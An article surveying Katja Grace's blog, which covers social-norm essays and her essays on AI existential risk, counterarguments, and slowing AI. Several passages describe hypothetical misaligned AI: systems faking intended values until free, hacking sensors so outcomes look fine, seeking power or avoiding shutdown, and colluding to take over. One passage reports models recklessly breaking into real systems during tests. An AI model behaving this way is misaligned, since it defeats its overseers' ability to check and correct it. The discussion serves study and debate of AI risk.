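# World Spirit Sock Puppet: Katja Grace's blog and its essays on AI risk

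## The blog, its predecessors and its essays on other subjects

World Spirit Sock Puppet is the personal blog of Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She writes there about AI, reasoning, social norms, films and small puzzles of everyday life. On her personal website, *Katja Grace*, she lists expert prediction, signalling and anthropic reasoning (what a person can infer from their own existence) among her research subjects. The blog's best-known posts are two long essays from 2022, one on weaknesses in the argument that AI threatens human survival and one on slowing AI down.

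Grace's day job is at AI Impacts, a research group that she co-founded. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she described it as a largely separate project within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation. The group wants to know when AI will become very capable, whether the change will be abrupt, and whether AI is likely to destroy humanity's future. Nobody can research those questions directly, so the staff mostly work on easier ones that help answer them. Grace's example was how fast cotton gins improved, and whether Eli Whitney's was a leap or much like the ones before it. The answer is one data point on how often technologies improve abruptly, which bears on whether AI will.

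AI Impacts also runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks AI researchers when they expect machines to reach various abilities and how risky they think the results will be. Its rounds include those in 2016 and 2023. Grace explained in a forum comment that the team tried to keep worried researchers from dominating the replies by leaving the subject vague in its invitations and offering most participants about $50 for 15 minutes. When the team checked the 2016 round, it found that respondents were demographically similar to a random set of people who had not replied.

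### From Meteuphoric to "world spirit sock stack"

Grace started her first blog, Meteuphoric, in the late 2000s and later kept a second, Worldly Positions, on Tumblr. World Spirit Sock Puppet followed in 2020 and became her main outlet. In the 2023 interview, Hear This Idea listed the two older blogs as places where she wrote only "indirectly". The blog also has a Substack edition called "world spirit sock stack". Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *world spirit sock stack*, says it was founded around 2022 and lists 186 issues. In her author's note there, Grace describes herself as "professionally worried" at AI Impacts.

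Grace also copied the Worldly Positions archive to Substack, because readers without a Tumblr account had trouble browsing it. The import accidentally published her private drafts too. She hurried to take them down, decided that the worst of them was some abandoned poetry, and found a few she thought worth finishing. The old posts she recommended include one on the composition of the ego in a sandbox video game and another that moves from warmth and coldness to the sincerity of old advertisements.

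Many of Grace's essays are cross-posted, meaning that the same essay is published on more than one site, usually her blog, the AI Impacts blog, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum is for people trying to work out how to do the most good. A line at the top of a copy usually names the site of origin. On LessWrong, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" is credited to the AI Impacts blog and "We don't trade with ants" to her personal blog. Grace also listed "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk" (August 2024) on her Substack as a post from the AI Impacts blog. Each site keeps its own comments and votes, so the replies to one essay may be spread over several pages. The longest arguments about most of her essays are on LessWrong.

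LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users who have earned more karma count for more. A post's karma is the weighted total. Karma measures approval at the time of reading, and forum users point out that a fashionable topic or an easy read also attracts votes. Moderators "curate" a small number of posts, which are displayed prominently on the site and emailed to subscribers. In the annual LessWrong Review, users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year, so an essay has to hold up after the first excitement has passed.

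### Guilt by association, debts and habits of thought

Most of the posts on other subjects are short. Grace typically takes something familiar, describes it as though nobody had noticed it before, and asks what incentives it creates. A good example is *Association taxes are collusion subsidies*, which she published on 27 May 2025.

There she examines the norm of guilt by association. When people come to object to something about Bob, they also blame Alice for spending time with him, even with no sign that she had any part in it. Grace argues that this gives Alice a stake in Bob's reputation, much like a shareholder's stake in a company. Because her standing falls a little when his does, she has a reason to promote him and to keep the public from looking at him too closely. The people best placed to see Bob's faults are those near him, and by the time they are near enough to see anything,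 they already have the same stake. The norm, which people defend as a way to expose vice, therefore gives the best witnesses a reason to keep quiet.

Grace allows that the norm may do more good than harm. She predicts, without offering data, that people would publicly report small wrongs more often if spending time with enemies were common and so implied less endorsement.

The strongest objection came from a reader who thought guilt by association mostly encourages people to report wrongdoing. In this reader's view, people blame associates who knew and kept silent but rarely blame one who exposes the wrongdoer, so whoever reports first benefits. For small wrongs, the reader added, Alice already has a strong reason to say nothing because she wants to keep her friend, and a slight risk to her reputation hardly changes that.

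A little algebra, which neither side uses, shows where they differ. Let *s* be the damage to Alice if Bob's conduct comes out after she has kept quiet, *p* the chance that it comes out without her help, and *e* the share of the damage that she suffers even if she reports him herself. If she stays silent, she suffers *p* × *s* on average. If she reports him, she suffers *e* × *s* and loses the friendship. A harsher norm raises *s*, which pushes Alice towards reporting when *p* is larger than *e* and towards silence when it is smaller. So the objection is right about a large fraud that others are about to discover, provided that the public forgives informers. Grace is right about minor misconduct that nobody else would notice, as long as the person who reports it still suffers some of the damage. Her prediction is about small wrongs, so her argument is the stronger one there, though the effect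 may be slight.

A later point in the exchange gives Grace more support. Another reader cited advice that Elizabeth Warren recalled getting from Larry Summers, that insiders get a hearing from powerful people but do not criticise other insiders. The objector answered that insiders hold back because their colleagues would dislike the criticism, which has nothing to do with guilt by association. The reply was that the colleagues would dislike it because they share a reputation with the person being criticised. The objector then conceded. Blame by association gives Alice more reason to expose her own friend but less reason to expose a friend's friend, and most of a person's friends are also friends of their other friends. In a close-knit circle, the overall effect is therefore to encourage silence, as Grace said, though for a different reason. The argument is weaker for someone whose one disreputable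 acquaintance knows nobody else in the circle.

*Secondary forces of debt* (June 2024) applies the same method to owing. If Bob owes Alice something, Alice has a reason to look after Bob, at least until he pays, but Bob would be relieved if Alice disappeared. At large scale, the first incentive is known as "too big to fail", when creditors rescue a debtor they cannot afford to lose. Grace proposes a counterpart, "too big to succeed", where people owe someone so much that they would rather take away that person's power than provide it. She extends the idea to favours. A friend who has promised a lift to the airport, for example, may feel guiltily pleased when the flight is cancelled. She also applies it to money, which she treats as a debt that society owes to whoever holds it. This might explain some of the resentment of wealth. She tentatively advises avoiding debts of all kinds.

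Several readers replied that most formal debts pass to the lender's heirs, so Bob gains nothing from Alice's death. This refutes the simplest version of the claim for a mortgage, but not for favours and undocumented loans, which often lapse when the lender dies. It also doesn't cover cases where debtors can change the rules. One reader cited the pogroms against Jewish moneylenders in Europe, in which killing the lenders also wiped out people's debts to them. The advice is harder to defend than the observation because, as another reader noted, people who care for elderly relatives have such obligations all the time, and avoiding them would mean giving up much of ordinary human life.

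*Mental software updates* (February 2025) is mostly a list. Grace compares the brain to a computer that could run many programs but tends to run the same few, and lists fourteen things that might change them, including meditation, trauma, a new responsibility such as a child, a different group of friends, drugs and "religion, somehow". She complains that people come across these one at a time, as when a friend recommends a therapist who happens to practise cognitive behavioural therapy, and that nobody goes through all the options. One commenter thought the list covered less than a tenth of what matters because it leaves out nearly all ordinary learning, such as a mathematician getting used to a new concept, someone coining a needed word, or the invention of writing. The commenter conceded that the share would be higher for changes in emotional and social life, which seem to be what Grace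 mostly had in mind.

Some posts on the older blog, Meteuphoric, were more technical. In "SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead" (2010), Grace discussed the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Suppose that life starts on a thousand planets and one civilisation gets through. If the obstacle comes early, perhaps only one planet ever reaches humanity's present stage. If it comes late, all thousand reach that stage and 999 then fail. The sky looks equally empty in both cases. But under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule in anthropic reasoning, people should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it places in their situation. This multiplies the odds of a late obstacle by a thousand, so humanity's prospects look worse. The argument's weak point is SIA itself,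 which many philosophers reject because it also favours any theory of a more populous universe before any astronomical evidence is considered.

Grace discussed anthropic reasoning again on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2022. She also talked about how to make decisions about relationships without seeming cold, and about being "groupstruck", her word for failing to act on a danger because nobody around you is acting. Other Substack posts from 2024 and 2025 are about the television series *Twin Peaks*, the contents of her Facebook feed, whether suffering is as deep as people find it, and the film *Wicked*.

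### The ideas behind the AI essays, and the posts of 2026

Readers of the essays on AI need to know a few terms. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The standard argument for AI as an existential risk is that very capable systems with the wrong goals would achieve those goals at humanity's expense.

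Much then depends on what having a goal means. A goal-directed system acts to bring about particular outcomes, but Grace argues that the term covers several different things. In her interview with Hear This Idea, she gave the example of an assistant that books an appointment by checking the calendar, working out what else is going on and calling the right person. This is goal-directed enough for an employer, even though the assistant need not be trying to maximise anything.

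A utility maximiser is much stricter. It scores all outcomes on one fixed numerical scale and always takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If it can have either a sure 40 points or an even chance of 100 or nothing, it always takes the gamble, whatever the points stand for, because the gamble's expected value is 50.

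One reason to expect AI systems to become like that is the coherence argument, which holds that an agent with inconsistent preferences ends up worse off by its own standards, and so has reason to become more like a utility maximiser. The usual illustration is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A trader can keep offering it the fruit it prefers to the one it holds, in exchange for that fruit and a penny. After three trades, the agent has the fruit it started with and three pennies less. The danger comes from convergent instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any final goal. Even a system with a harmless-sounding purpose might therefore compete with people for power.

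After the *Wicked* post of June 2025, Grace wrote partly about her surveys, and that October AI Impacts published her answers to questions about their methodology. In April 2026 she posted on LessWrong during Inkhaven 2, a writing residency. According to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026* (2026), about 55 residents each committed to publishing at least 500 words a day for the month. Two of her essays from that month are about AI, and on Substack both are labelled Meteuphoric, the name of her old blog.

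In the earlier of the pair, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (25 April), Grace (2026) asks why AI should be more worrying than previous technologies, and separates two changes. One is that thinking becomes an industrial product, cheap and plentiful. It also becomes easier to concentrate in a few hands, because until now each person has had one brain's worth of thought and has kept some of it for their own use, including for politics and bargaining. The other is the arrival of "new guys", her term for agents with interests of their own. Companies can create them in huge numbers, and nobody knows much about their values. She thinks neither change would probably cause extinction on its own, and that a glut of thinking might be excellent. She fears the combination, in which most of the new thinking power ends up with the new agents.

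Two days later, Grace (2026) applied this to jobs in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*. She argues that mass unemployment and extinction both come from more capable agents with different goals taking over the ways humans get what they want. Those ways include wages, investment, alliances, persuasion and politics, and she finds it implausible that people could be useless as workers and still do well at the rest. People usually separate the two disasters, treating unemployment as the realistic worry and extinction as science fiction, or caring only about extinction. Grace grants that either could happen without the other, and that losing wages alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably not the end of humanity.

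In a LessWrong reply to *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, a commenter argued that whether the two risks are the same depends on whether alignment is hard. If developers can make AI obey them, the commenter said, extinction is no longer the main danger, and the main ordinary worry is that a few companies control everything. Grace's argument is compatible with this, since it applies to AI agents with agendas of their own. But the objection narrows the claim in her title, because workers could lose their jobs to perfectly obedient machines, and what happened to them next would depend on the machines' owners.

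## "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case"

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the gaps Grace saw in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. The essay is dated 31 August 2022 and appeared on LessWrong on 14 October. AI Impacts summarised it as "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk." Grace wrote it without reviewing the literature and warned that others might already have filled some of the gaps.

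By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She states the case in three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have such bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

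Grace gives three reasons to expect goal-directed AI systems: they are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and, according to the coherence argument, a slightly goal-directed system should become more so. Their goals would probably be bad because nobody knows how to specify what humans want or how to instil a chosen goal, and most other goals give a system reason to control everything. A goal such as maximising a company's revenue might look useful until the system had enough power to do serious harm. AI systems could take over quickly, through new technology or repeated self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

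Of the sixteen objections, two concern goal-directedness, four the badness of the goals, nine the takeover, and one the whole argument. After each, Grace describes what the world might look like if the objection matters. Readers can now compare some of these descriptions with the world of late 2026.

### Goals without maximising

To show why a utility maximiser would conflict with nearly everyone, Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take it from the other.

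Grace also describes "pseudo-agents", systems that push towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. Everything with goals in the physical world is one, because perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to something close to a perfect maximiser, such as a machine that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. A weak pseudo-agent is even less like a maximiser than a human is. Her example is a robot with a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. A designer could choose the reflexes so that the house reliably ends up tidy, but the robot would not look for strange new ways to tidy it, and nothing would push it to become more consistent.

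Grace thinks buyers might prefer AI systems that stop short of maximising. A goal-directed system is valuable because its owner can name an objective and leave the planning to the system, and a maximiser would do more of the planning. But if slightly wrong goals make a maximiser catastrophic, they should also cause many smaller unpleasant surprises for customers who cannot say exactly what they want. The most profitable system would have agency only up to the point where, for the buyer, the side effects of adding more outweigh the extra help. That is probably too much agency for society's good, since some of the harm falls on other people, but it may be far short of maximising. Grace notes that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways.

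Jenner and Treutlein (2022) published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, five days after the essay reached LessWrong. Their argument doesn't rely on utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and argue that the danger depends on how hard the objective is. A weak pseudo-agent could drive a car across town. But if all of humanity is currently unable to do something, a system that can do it must use a new approach almost by definition, and they expect most such approaches to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition would keep making the objectives harder, since an election campaign would need a better AI if its opponent had a powerful one. They agree that people will avoid systems they know to be harmful, but fear that people won't notice the harm, or that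 safety methods will work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

This is a good answer to the example of the tidying robot, which will never cure a disease that medicine has failed to cure. It is less convincing about the dangerous steps, since a route can be new without involving seizing power, as with a proof that no human had thought of.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that narrow systems of this sort can exist but won't matter. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build a system with a zealous drive for control. The tamer systems would then have to stop it. It would be inconsistent to call them safe because they do no ruthless long-term planning while relying on them to foresee everything the zealous one might plan.

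Grace's other objection to this step is that nobody has measured how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. If this objection matters, she wrote, the AI economy might have little demand for agents. Customers would mostly want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world.

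That picture no longer fits the leading models, which in late 2026 work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies plainly want agents, but this does not show that they want maximisers. An agent that repairs a program and then stops is closer to another of Grace's pictures, in which AI systems behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable and rarely do anything shocking. Demand for agents also does not show how the same systems would behave with far more power.

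### Values and faces

Grace also asks how far the goals of AI systems would have to be from human goals to cause a catastrophe, assuming the systems have strong goals. People's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. A future run by an AI system with values in that range might be no worse for a given person than one run by other people. Training might get a system that close, since people also seem to learn values partly from examples, and more data should improve the fit. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and fakes the intended values until it is free, because its real values could be almost anything. In an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter, Future Matters, she said this question of closeness was important to her own view, though she had heard no decisive argument on it.

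Many people in the field expect near misses to be fatal because of a 2009 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, who argued that value is fragile. If a description of human values leaves out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that this shows what happens when a component is missing, but is little evidence of what happens when the components are slightly off. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She included eight machine-made faces, not specially chosen, to show this. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She suspects that people remembered Yudkowsky's lesson and did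 not revise it when machines began to learn from examples.

Soares told Grace to wake him when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The joke depends on the difference between generating a typical face and searching for the image that a classifier scores as most face-like. Such a search tends to produce something grotesque, because it exploits errors in the scoring that ordinary photographs never expose. Soares thinks an AI system pursuing a goal is more like the search.

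One reader objected that nobody uses face models that way, and posted a generator's most probable face, which looked normal. Another answered that nobody with a goal wants the most probable result. Someone trying to write a very good essay wants the best one, and the most probable essay according to a language model is a single word. Others doubted that agents maximise in this sense. An image designed to maximally excite a person's face-detecting circuits would probably look monstrous too, but people don't choose their friends by how strongly they set off a friend detector.

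Jenner and Treutlein were more exact about which errors matter. Let *U* be the value people really place on each outcome and *U′* the value an AI system has learned to place on it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than a small amount *ε*. The system picks the outcome with the highest *U′*. At worst, *U′* is *ε* too high for that outcome and *ε* too low for the best one, so the loss is at most 2*ε*. Grace is therefore right about errors that are small everywhere. Jenner and Treutlein worry about learned values that are nearly perfect in ordinary cases and completely wrong in a few. Their example is an AI system that hacks the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. People who reward whatever looks good to them will reward this too. Another reader responded to the analogy by saying that humans are excellent judges of faces but much poorer judges of whether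 a world is good.

The AI-generated faces support Grace's view of how well machines can imitate, but they don't show what happens when a machine searches hard for the best result. Current models do some of both, because developers train them first to imitate human text and then to earn rewards for good answers.

In Grace's hopeful picture, systems trained to care about what people care about "usually pretty much do, as far as we can tell". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some evidence on this. Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real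 and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. This looks like the kind of error Jenner and Treutlein described, where a system behaves acceptably in familiar conditions and badly in unusual ones. But a handful of incidents cannot show how close the models' values usually are to human ones. Because the testers had misinformed the models, it is also hard to tell whether the behaviour came from bad values or bad judgement.

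Grace also objects that AI systems may care only about the near future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing does not stop to gather resources that would help them play better. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals extending only a few years ahead are dangerous enough if a system could take over within a year.

### Whether AI systems could take control

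Grace thinks introductions to AI risk get human history wrong when, as they often do, they claim that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and infer that something more intelligent still would dominate humans. She writes that human-level intelligence by itself achieves "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Her example compares Alice, a stone-age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, along with banks, instant messaging and millions of people to work with.

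Grace uses the Manhattan Project to argue that an AI system somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society at making weapons. Building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann helping. The AI system would more likely sell its work, as people do, and its owners would probably keep the money. Grace concedes that AI systems are probably better placed than people to absorb recorded knowledge and to coordinate, so her argument counts mainly against a sudden takeover by a few of them.

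Byrnes took most of this as a reason to think AI might overpower humanity later than people expect, which is not much comfort. Groups of humans may achieve more than individuals, but AIs will eventually form groups too, and they can copy themselves. Once they can start their own companies, they will need only each other's trust. Grace raised a similar worry in 2026, about companies creating "new guys" in huge numbers.

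Jenner and Treutlein also argued that people will keep building stronger systems until some can overpower humanity. A reader answered that the strength needed to do so will keep rising, because people will get better at controlling AI and may have other AI systems to help. The reader pointed out that the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, despite having far deadlier weapons. Coups need many people, and they often fail because the plotters can't rely on one another. The danger from AI may therefore depend largely on whether AI systems would collude. One of the two admitted that their reply had not dealt with this well, but thought that people could lose control without any conspiracy. Humans might legally own the whole economy and still find it harder and harder to get what they want.

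Grace also doubts that taking over the universe is a sensible step towards most goals. She wants some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe would help if it took no effort, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea is laughable. It would be easier for a powerful AI system, but the argument requires it to be so much easier that it becomes the obvious best move. She imagines AI systems trying to raise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. Everyone buys incredible amounts from Amazon, perhaps too much, but murdering all humans is never the best strategy. This is persuasive about one system with a modest aim. But another reader pointed out that with a great many systems, safety requires that none of the very capable ones has an aim that makes trying to take over worthwhile.

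The other objections about control can be put briefly:

- People with AI tools may do nearly as well as AI agents on large, important tasks.
- Employers may avoid systems whose values they cannot check.
- Intelligence may matter less than money, allies and social standing. Elephants do not rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.
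- The total amount of AI thinking may at first be tiny beside humanity's.
- AI that helps to improve AI may do so slowly, as other technologies have helped to improve technology.
- "Control", "power" and "alignment with human values" may be too vague to support the argument.
- Some tasks may have little "headroom", meaning room to do much better than humans already do. Forks are already about as good as they can be, and AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead.

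On the headroom for AI to outperform humans, Soares pointed to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, as a sign of how much better engineering could become. Jenner and Treutlein argued that the case for danger requires headroom only in some valuable tasks and in taking over the world.

Grace expected that if headroom is scarce, a brief golden age of science would be followed by very fast progress only where thinking had been the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine. Late 2026 looks a little like this. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the proof of the main result is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A month earlier, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported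 in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that growth in output per hour over the past year was at the low end of its two-year range. But weak productivity growth does not show that other work lacks headroom. Companies may need years to reorganise around new tools, and the figure covers the whole economy, not only AI's effects.

The topology result also illustrates an exception that Grace noted, in a footnote, to her point about societies and individuals. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to fields where a society can solve only the problems that its best individuals can. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten. The first AI system to solve a ten would then overtake all of human society while being only slightly better than the best human.

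### The same argument about corporations

For her last objection, Grace restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Their goals differ from human goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They can do things far beyond any individual. The same reasoning implies that the future will very likely be bad, yet hardly anyone thinks corporations will end humanity. Someone might reply that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to pose such a threat. Grace answers that the original argument must then mention those differences. If this objection matters, the future with AI might look like the present, in which powerful organisations seek power and cause problems that people can keep more or less under control.

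Jenner and Treutlein respond that corporations differ from AI systems in having no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because a corporation contains only a small share of the world's people, who agree only partly with its aims and have trouble coordinating. Readers on the EA Forum added that employees can refuse to do objectionable things and that large conspiracies leak, whereas copies of one AI system might neither refuse nor leak. Another commenter thought the comparison supported concern about AI risk, since corporations are racing to build AI.

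These replies fix the argument, but they make it depend on AI systems becoming far more capable than any organisation and cooperating much better than employees do. Grace disputed both points when she wrote about power. Her comparison is a stronger objection to the case as she stated it than to the revised version.

She ends by guessing, before reviewing other people's arguments, that enough of the uncertainties might turn out in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she does not see "how one would come to think it was overwhelmingly likely". One reader suggested listing the obstacles to each of her hopeful scenarios, and thought the list might persuade someone that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. The reader's own estimate was 80%.

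### Reception and the 2024 follow-up

A LessWrong moderator curated the essay despite disagreeing with most of its arguments, or at least thinking they left out important considerations from earlier discussions. The moderator still found it very valuable to take each argument seriously. A later reviewer called the essay one of the clearest and most comprehensive collections of counterarguments and found the part on goal-directedness especially useful. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the essay came 18th of the 168 posts in the final vote, out of 5,330 published that year.

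In August 2024, Grace and the forecaster Nathan Young published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which gives a short summary and a few counterarguments for nearly all of the ten. The argument about competent agents with the wrong goals is close to the 2022 case, and the comparison with corporations reappears beneath it. Several of the others do not require AI systems to have bad goals. For instance, AI might help people invent catastrophic weapons, or speed up events until humans can no longer make meaningful choices about them.

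Grace and Young also tested the arguments on about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main poll, as Grace reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. The average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools and the speed of change, raised estimates more than arguments about bad new agents. The appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive.

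In an earlier round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Those numbers are small, and Grace called the whole exercise "scrappy". As a control, some participants read a passage headed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, though it was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. They rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

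## "Let's think about slowing down AI"

Grace doubted that AI was almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but she thought the danger serious enough to ask why the people who feared it so rarely tried to stop anyone building it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people should think carefully about the idea before dismissing it, and that the first guess about whether to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably". She was undecided about particular measures.

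She complains partly about a double standard. In a conversation she imagines, people who fear AI propose to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. Someone then suggests trying to stop the dangerous machine instead. They dismiss this as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

She counts three things as slowing down AI:

- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as would happen if funding fell
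- moving people and money from riskier work to other work, for example away from very large models
- halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which might mean for ever

Her suggestions include public demonstrations of risk, limits on computing hardware, and agreements between labs about when to pause. Journals could also verify results and record who found them first without publishing the details. The physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

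### The case against trying

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had argued the other side that August in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* The version on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) opens by imagining that oil companies and environmental activists belong to one "fossil fuel community". People from Exxon and Greenpeace would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He says AI safety works like this because the people trying to make AI safe mix freely with the people making it more powerful.

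In Grace's summary, Alexander objects that pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless competitors would develop advanced AI first. He also argues that a worldwide agreement would be extremely hard to reach, and that campaigning against AI researchers would betray useful friends, who might then take safety less seriously. After Michael Trazzi published an interview with Grace, part of which was titled "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress", Alexander said he was not sure that he and Grace really disagreed.

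Steven Byrnes, who also replied to her earlier essay, had predicted that regulation would fail because nearly everyone likes new technology, which creates jobs and cures diseases. Other people told Grace that a delay would only postpone death by a few years, or that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it added. She also suspected some less noble motives, such as that people who expect AI to end ageing may not want to die just before it does.

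### Technologies that people have held back

Many of these objections assume that nobody can resist a valuable technology for long. Grace replies that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could. Nobody builds a machine that spreads caviar on roads, because nobody would gain from it. An AI system that would probably kill its makers belongs in the same category. People might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to.

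She then lists technologies that do seem valuable but have developed slowly because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and recreational drugs. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers in genetic engineering organised a moratorium on their own work and later agreed guidelines that prohibited some experiments.

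Human cloning and genetic enhancement are probably Grace's best examples. They might make a country more competitive, yet many countries barely pursue them, and Grace knows of no explicit agreement among those countries to hold back. A scientist in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce genetically altered babies went to prison. But the temptation is much weaker than with AI, because a government would wait decades for any benefit from enhanced children, while a company can sell a better AI model within months.

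Even without deliberate restraint, people can leave valuable ideas undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans.

More generally, Grace suspects that in discussions of AI risk, "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". By her account, people call a regulation worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, treat a delay that cannot last for ever as no delay at all, and assume that the profits from AI will overwhelm any finite penalty. She admits that this may be unfair. The complaint resembles her objection in the earlier essay that nobody had measured the pressure towards goal-directed AI. It is a good reason to ask how strong each force is, but we cannot tell from her list how strong the forces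 on AI are.

Readers questioned some of the examples. One pointed out that society had held back nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons, so the same pattern with AI would leave us with the military systems but without many of the benefits. Another replied that only about four countries had acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, and that this had been good enough so far. Limiting the spread would not have been good enough if the first bomb had ignited the atmosphere, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

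Others asked why governments would stop AI when, even after a pandemic, they still funded experiments that make viruses more dangerous. One answer was that the United States had already taken the drastic step of denying advanced AI chips to China. This shows that a government will interfere with AI at great expense, though in this case it was slowing a rival rather than itself.

### Coordination without treaties

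Grace thinks people who call coordination hopeless usually picture every country signing a treaty that each would like to break. Her counterexample is that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand. Nobody has to enforce this, because almost nobody would benefit from eating sand and almost everybody knows it. If building advanced AI is bad even for the person who builds it, coordinating not to build it might mostly require spreading good information.

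Coordination can also survive when people see a benefit in breaking from it. Many people think Victorian clothes look better than modern ones, but they don't wear them in the street because it would be odd. Norms about acceptable speech can spread even if few people agree with the reasons for them, because people who don't support them risk public shaming. Grace thinks concern about AI could spread in these ways, and that many places could pass similar laws without a central plan.

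One reader found a flaw in the comparison with sand. Nobody gains from the first spoonful, but an AI system that is 1% better than the last one usually produces better pictures or protein structure predictions, and kills nobody. Each small step therefore looks worth taking until one is fatal, and nobody knows which one that will be. If 99 labs decide to stop, one that disagrees can still go ahead. Good information would be enough only if it showed where the danger begins. Otherwise the world would need laws, or a stigma strong enough to stop the last lab.

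### Is it a race?

To answer the worry about losing a race, Grace compares three simple games. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and in an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In what she calls the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so both players lose 10 and a builder also loses the cost of building. The last game is a mixture, with a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds and an ordinary arms race otherwise. These are the payoffs for one player:

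| What happens | Arms race | Certain doom | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. If doom is certain, building is always worse, so a rival's project is no reason to start your own. With a 50% chance of doom, each player does best by copying the other.

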